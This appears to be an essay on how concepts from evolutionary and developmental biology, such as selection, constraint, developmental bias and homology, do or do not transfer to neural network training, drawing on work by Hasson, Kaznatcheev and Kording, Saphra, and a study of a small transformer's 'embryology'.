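Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare evolution with learning in brains and artificial networks. They argue that both fit a system to its surroundings through many small adjustments that require no understanding of the problem. In their analogy, the objective corresponds to natural selection, and the connections between neurons store what has worked, as genes do.

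They liken regularisation, which stops a flexible network from fitting noise, to the limits that physiology and the small size of most genetic changes place on evolution. On this view, a constraint is anything other than the pressure to perform well that shapes the result, which is close to the definition used here. However, they compare the genome both to the connection weights that learning adjusts and to the architecture. This matters because selection acts on the weights during training, while a fixed architecture can only constrain them.

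Hasson and colleagues also warn against reading a purpose into what a network learns. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range accurately but failed outside it, so it had not learned the general rule. They argue that anything inside such a network that resembles a sine wave is a by-product of the data and the fitting process, and that treating it as the network's goal repeats the mistake Gould and Lewontin criticised. But matching the curve within the training range lowered the loss, and the experiment doesn't establish whether a sine-like component inside the network would help with that.

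Erden and Faltings (2025) make a similar comparison in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*. They argue that machine learning neglects development, as did the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics but said little about how bodies develop. However, a network's parameter-function map is a counterpart to the genotype-phenotype map. It is much simpler than an embryo's development, and researchers can calculate its result exactly for any setting of the weights.

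### Training as development

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, choose the other comparison. Their evolving population consists of the papers and code that researchers publish each year. New papers borrow design choices from earlier ones, and some choices spread while others disappear. They treat development as everything that turns a written description of an algorithm into a trained model, including training.

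For Kaznatcheev and Kording, a constraint exists when two parts have to match for the whole to work. In 2002, Kording had to write one piece of code to calculate a network's loss and another to calculate the gradient, and a mismatch could ruin the model. By 2022, software could derive the gradient automatically, so Kaznatcheev could change the loss without rewriting anything else. They call an innovation that removes a constraint in this way a deconstraint. Gradient descent is another of their examples, because it adjusts the weights to suit whatever architecture researchers choose.

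| In biology | If training is evolution | If training is development |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Description of the algorithm |
| Development | Rule from weights to function | Coding and training |
| Selection | Training loss | Researchers' choice of designs |
| Constraint | Whatever favours or excludes features apart from the loss | Parts of a design that must match |

Suppose edge filters recur because they lower the loss. If training is compared to natural selection, then selection explains the filters. If training is compared to an organism's development, the filters are a product of development, and selection occurs only when researchers keep the designs that perform well. The first comparison is more useful for explaining features within a training run, and the second for explaining why so many networks have similar designs.

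### A step that already follows the loss

According to *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a Darwinian process requires replicating units, hereditary variation and selection. An ordinary training run has only one network, which doesn't reproduce. More importantly, mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, and selection then sorts them, whereas gradient descent calculates each step from the loss and so never produces a set of variants for selection to sort.

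Researchers can also train a network by trial and error. *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* (2026) describes a method that adds a random amount to each connection in one copy of a network and subtracts the same amounts in another. The method tests both copies and the original on a sequence of 100 symbols, then keeps whichever has the lowest loss. The variation is random, and a separate step selects among the versions by comparing their losses.

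The two methods are more alike than they seem. If the random amounts are small and come from the same bell curve for every weight, the average change that this method keeps points in the direction of gradient descent. Individual changes also include random movement in other directions, most of which cancels out on average. (Between equally good solutions, such a search mostly drifts, whereas the noise in stochastic gradient descent can favour one representation, as in Ziyin and Chuang's alignment theorem.)

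Although a gradient step has no separate sorting stage, we can still distinguish the effect of selection from the effect of how readily features change. Let $z$ be the strengths of some features, and let $J$ record how much each strength changes when we change each weight that feeds into it. For a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} \beta, \qquad \beta = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

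Here $\beta$ measures how much the loss $L$ would fall if each feature became slightly stronger, so it represents selection. The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ describes how easily the features change and which ones change together, so it corresponds to developmental bias. Research on the human chin used a formula of the same form to separate selection on a trait from its correlations with other traits.

Suppose a network's output is $3w_A + w_B$, its target is 1, and both weights start at zero. The first feature contributes $3w_A$ and the second $w_B$. Either could supply the whole output, and increasing either contribution by the same amount reduces the loss equally. But gradient descent moves $w_A$ three times as far as $w_B$, and each unit of $w_A$ has three times the effect on the output, so the features end up contributing 0.9 and 0.1. Selection explains why both contributions grow, but the ninefold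 difference between them comes from the architecture.

The same formula allows for by-products, because strengthening a useful feature can also strengthen a useless one that depends on the same weights. However, $J$ changes as a non-linear network learns, so a feature's history can't be reduced to one fixed bias. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the changes to individual weights, which alters the balance between features.

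The argument about waiting for a common variant to appear doesn't transfer directly, because gradient descent can strengthen a feature that is barely present, as long as a slight increase lowers the loss. If only the complete feature would help, the optimiser may have no gradient to follow.

The closest counterpart to undirected variation is the set of random starting weights. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) gives an extreme example, a network of 20 randomly connected nodes whose connections never change. Frank fitted a regression to the nodes' values, and it predicted a signal two time units ahead using only seven of the nodes. The fitting chose among random responses but didn't shape them, whereas ordinary training can do both. Frank treats natural selection and machine learning as different ways of learning, but says no well-developed theory predicts whether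 the circuits they produce must differ in essential ways.

### What separate runs share

Two networks with different random seeds have no common ancestor to inherit weights from, so their shared features cannot be an accident preserved from an ancestor's history. Biologists have to consider that explanation when a form recurs across species, and it may account for the five digits of land vertebrates.

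Independently trained networks usually share an architecture, training data and code, and language models often share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Two separately trained copies of one model are therefore more like genetically identical animals raised in the same surroundings than like a shark and a dolphin. Their similarity shows that training reliably produces the same result, but it doesn't show that separate lineages evolved the same solution.

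Shared design choices can also make a feature common by accident. For example, if many developers copy a tokenizer that splits long numbers into three-digit chunks, their models may all develop the periodic number features that suit it.

Some models also learn from other models' outputs, which is closer still to homology. A small model trained to imitate a larger one could develop similar features even if its weights start at random. Training data can also link models less directly. In a comment on another writer's essay, the neuroscientist Jan Kirchner summarises the argument that text about AI systems enters the training data of later models and influences their behaviour. Still, a model could copy another's behaviour without developing the same features, because outputs don't fully determine features.

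Biologists can define homology by how traits develop, not only by ancestry. In *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, Krickel and Goddu adapt a developmental account of when two traits count as the same and apply it to cognition. Under a similar account for neural networks, two features could count as the same if they arise through the same process, even though no weights passed from one network to the other.

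### Saphra's case for studying training

Butterfly breeders could test a constraint by selecting for a missing combination, but they couldn't restart evolution from the same point. With a neural network, researchers can repeat a run with the same starting weights and data order and change one thing. Kaznatcheev and Kording suggest that the archive of published and rejected papers could also help researchers replay the history of the field. In practice, developers of large models rarely release copies from intermediate stages of training, and even more rarely provide access to more than one run.

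Naomi Saphra argues that researchers need this history to understand why a model works as it does. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, but suggests borrowing several ideas from biology. A feature may be vestigial, or it may depend on another that formed earlier, as complex eyes depend on the ability to sense light. Features may also compete or arise as side effects of training. Vestigial features are plausible in language models because the models behave like simple counts of short word sequences early in training and learn other linguistic patterns later.

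In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly only to images of one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming, the network performed better, even though it is natural to assume that it needs them to classify images.

This is strong evidence that the network didn't need these neurons to perform well, but it doesn't show that they were vestigial, because they may never have been useful. A better test would be to suppress them only early in training in one run and only late in another. If early suppression slowed learning and late suppression did no harm, the neurons would probably have been useful for a time. Comparing the training loss would also help, since a feature can lower that loss and still make the network worse on new images.

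Saphra also uses differences between runs as evidence. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many seeds while everything else stays the same, they are more likely to be linked. Timing is also evidence, as with BERT's grammatical structure.

In another project, Saphra's co-authors trained text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the models formed distinct clusters, which handled new inputs differently. One cluster might have contained only models that had not finished learning, so the researchers examined earlier stages of training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it over time, although some others moved to a better cluster. The random seed can therefore have lasting effects on what a model learns.

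### A body plan shared by four language models

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took the comparison with development more literally. They studied a small transformer with about 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, trained for 50,000 steps on varied text. They compared four copies that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

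Their method measures how each head affects the prediction of each token. They vary the weights slightly at random, in a way that makes large increases in the overall loss unlikely. For token $y$ after context $x$, the susceptibility of head $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the change in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token and $L$ is the overall loss. A negative value means that changes which damage the head also tend to make this token harder to predict than usual, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value means that the head probably works against it.

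Each token therefore has a list of 16 numbers, one for each head. Wang and colleagues calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens and used UMAP, a method that places similar lists close together, to map them at several stages of training. They coloured the tokens by type, such as word endings, numbers and spaces.

The map looks like a long, thin body. A token's position along its length depends mainly on whether the heads generally promote or suppress that token, which accounts for 95% of the variation at the end of training. Word endings lie on one side of the body, and tokens that continue a repeated sequence lie on the other. This division became visible between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads formed.

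The map also revealed a structure that Wang and colleagues hadn't known about, which they call the spacing fin. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces and line breaks, and tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs. The model therefore seems to count spaces, although the researchers don't yet know how.

All four copies developed this general layout, including the fin. The heads that formed the induction circuit varied, but that alone means little because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A more meaningful difference is that two copies had two induction heads each and the other two had only one. The layout also developed differently across copies. In only two of them, a group of spacing tokens separated from the main body during training.

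Wang and colleagues conclude that the high-level organisation is to some degree a universal consequence of the architecture and the data. This is plausible, but the four copies also shared a loss, an optimiser and a tokenizer, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The tokenizer probably contributes to the fin, because it often represents spaces as separate tokens. Training with a different tokenizer would test this directly.

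The method also limits what we can infer about usefulness from the shared layout. Susceptibilities measure effects on the loss, so the map shows how heads contribute to predictions, not every feature they represent. Copies that make similar predictions might have similar maps even if some of their internal features differ. UMAP can also distort distances, although the researchers checked that the main patterns remained under a wide range of settings. It is unclear whether larger models have the same layout.

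### From similar neurons to natural abstractions

If similar features appear in animals and artificial networks, they might reflect something more general than a shared training set-up. In *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, Jan Kirchner points out that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines or edges at particular angles. Artificial networks develop similar representations. He infers that broad principles or abstractions underlie cognitive systems in different species and contexts.

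Kirchner also lists exceptions. Some mammals arrange these neurons in pinwheels, in which the preferred angle changes around a central point, while others don't. Reptiles have a cortex with three layers. He therefore expects the principles to be shared but the details to depend on anatomy, ancestry and environment, which resembles weak universality.

Pigeons, turtles and macaques are not independent cases, because they inherited much of their visual system from a common vertebrate ancestor. The fruit fly is better evidence for convergence because its lineage separated much earlier. Artificial networks don't share this ancestry, but the cause of their similarities to brains could be the visual world, a shared function, or both.

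Two systems can also respond similarly without having similar origins. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, imagines a scientist who notices that a light bulb gives off heat and builds a radiator to explain how. Both get hot when connected to electricity, but the bulb was designed to produce light, and its heat is a side effect. Likewise, a network trained to do a task may match brain activity even if the brain's ability to do that task arose as a by-product of something else. Elber-Dorozko argues that Hasson and colleagues, as well as Cao and Yamins, overemphasize the similarities between the histories of brains and networks.

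Even real convergence wouldn't establish that an abstraction is natural in Wentworth's sense. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that learners may share an abstraction because they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that a learner with a different architecture might not share it. For example, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes partly because both have a backbone. Squid, which are also aquatic predators but have no backbone, look quite different.

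The post's main example is an experiment by Fort and a colleague on image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label most photographs as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a network classify an apple as a toaster. Training classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once made them much harder to fool. The changes that still fooled them, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it looked like a mountain, also made more sense to people. This suggests that classifiers can differ greatly from people even when they label ordinary photographs the same way, and that a design choice can reduce the difference.

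A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon. The objection is partly right, because wings wouldn't recur without the physics that makes them work. But that physics doesn't determine every part of a wing. Similarly, the shared structure of images may not determine every feature a visual system learns.

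Wentworth's two conditions offer a more precise test. The angle of a long, straight edge meets the second condition, because we can work it out from either half of the edge. But the halves also tend to have similar colours and contrast, so knowing the angle doesn't make them independent, and the angle alone fails the first condition. A fuller description of the edge might meet both, but the fact that several species have neurons that respond to angles doesn't show that their brains use such a description.

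### Which parts of the argument transfer

The distinction between what selection favours and what a system can readily produce transfers to gradient training. Features can be by-products in training too, so a feature's present use may not explain its origin. Absolute limits also transfer, since no loss can make a network learn a function that its architecture can't express.

For neural networks, developmental bias has to be redefined as how readily features respond to changes in the weights and how much of weight space each solution occupies. Homology has to include shared designs and data, as well as models that learn from one another. It also has to be clear whether a claim about constraints is about features within a training run or the designs that researchers can develop.

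A feature's recurrence doesn't show that it is useful when the networks differ only in their seed. Similar bodies in sharks and dolphins are evidence for selection partly because their ancestors were so different, and these networks have no comparable differences. Arguments that depend on competition within a population also fail for a single training run. Dennett's reason for looking for adaptations first is weaker here too, because researchers can test for a constraint by changing the architecture, data or optimiser and retraining, instead of having to infer it from the finished network.
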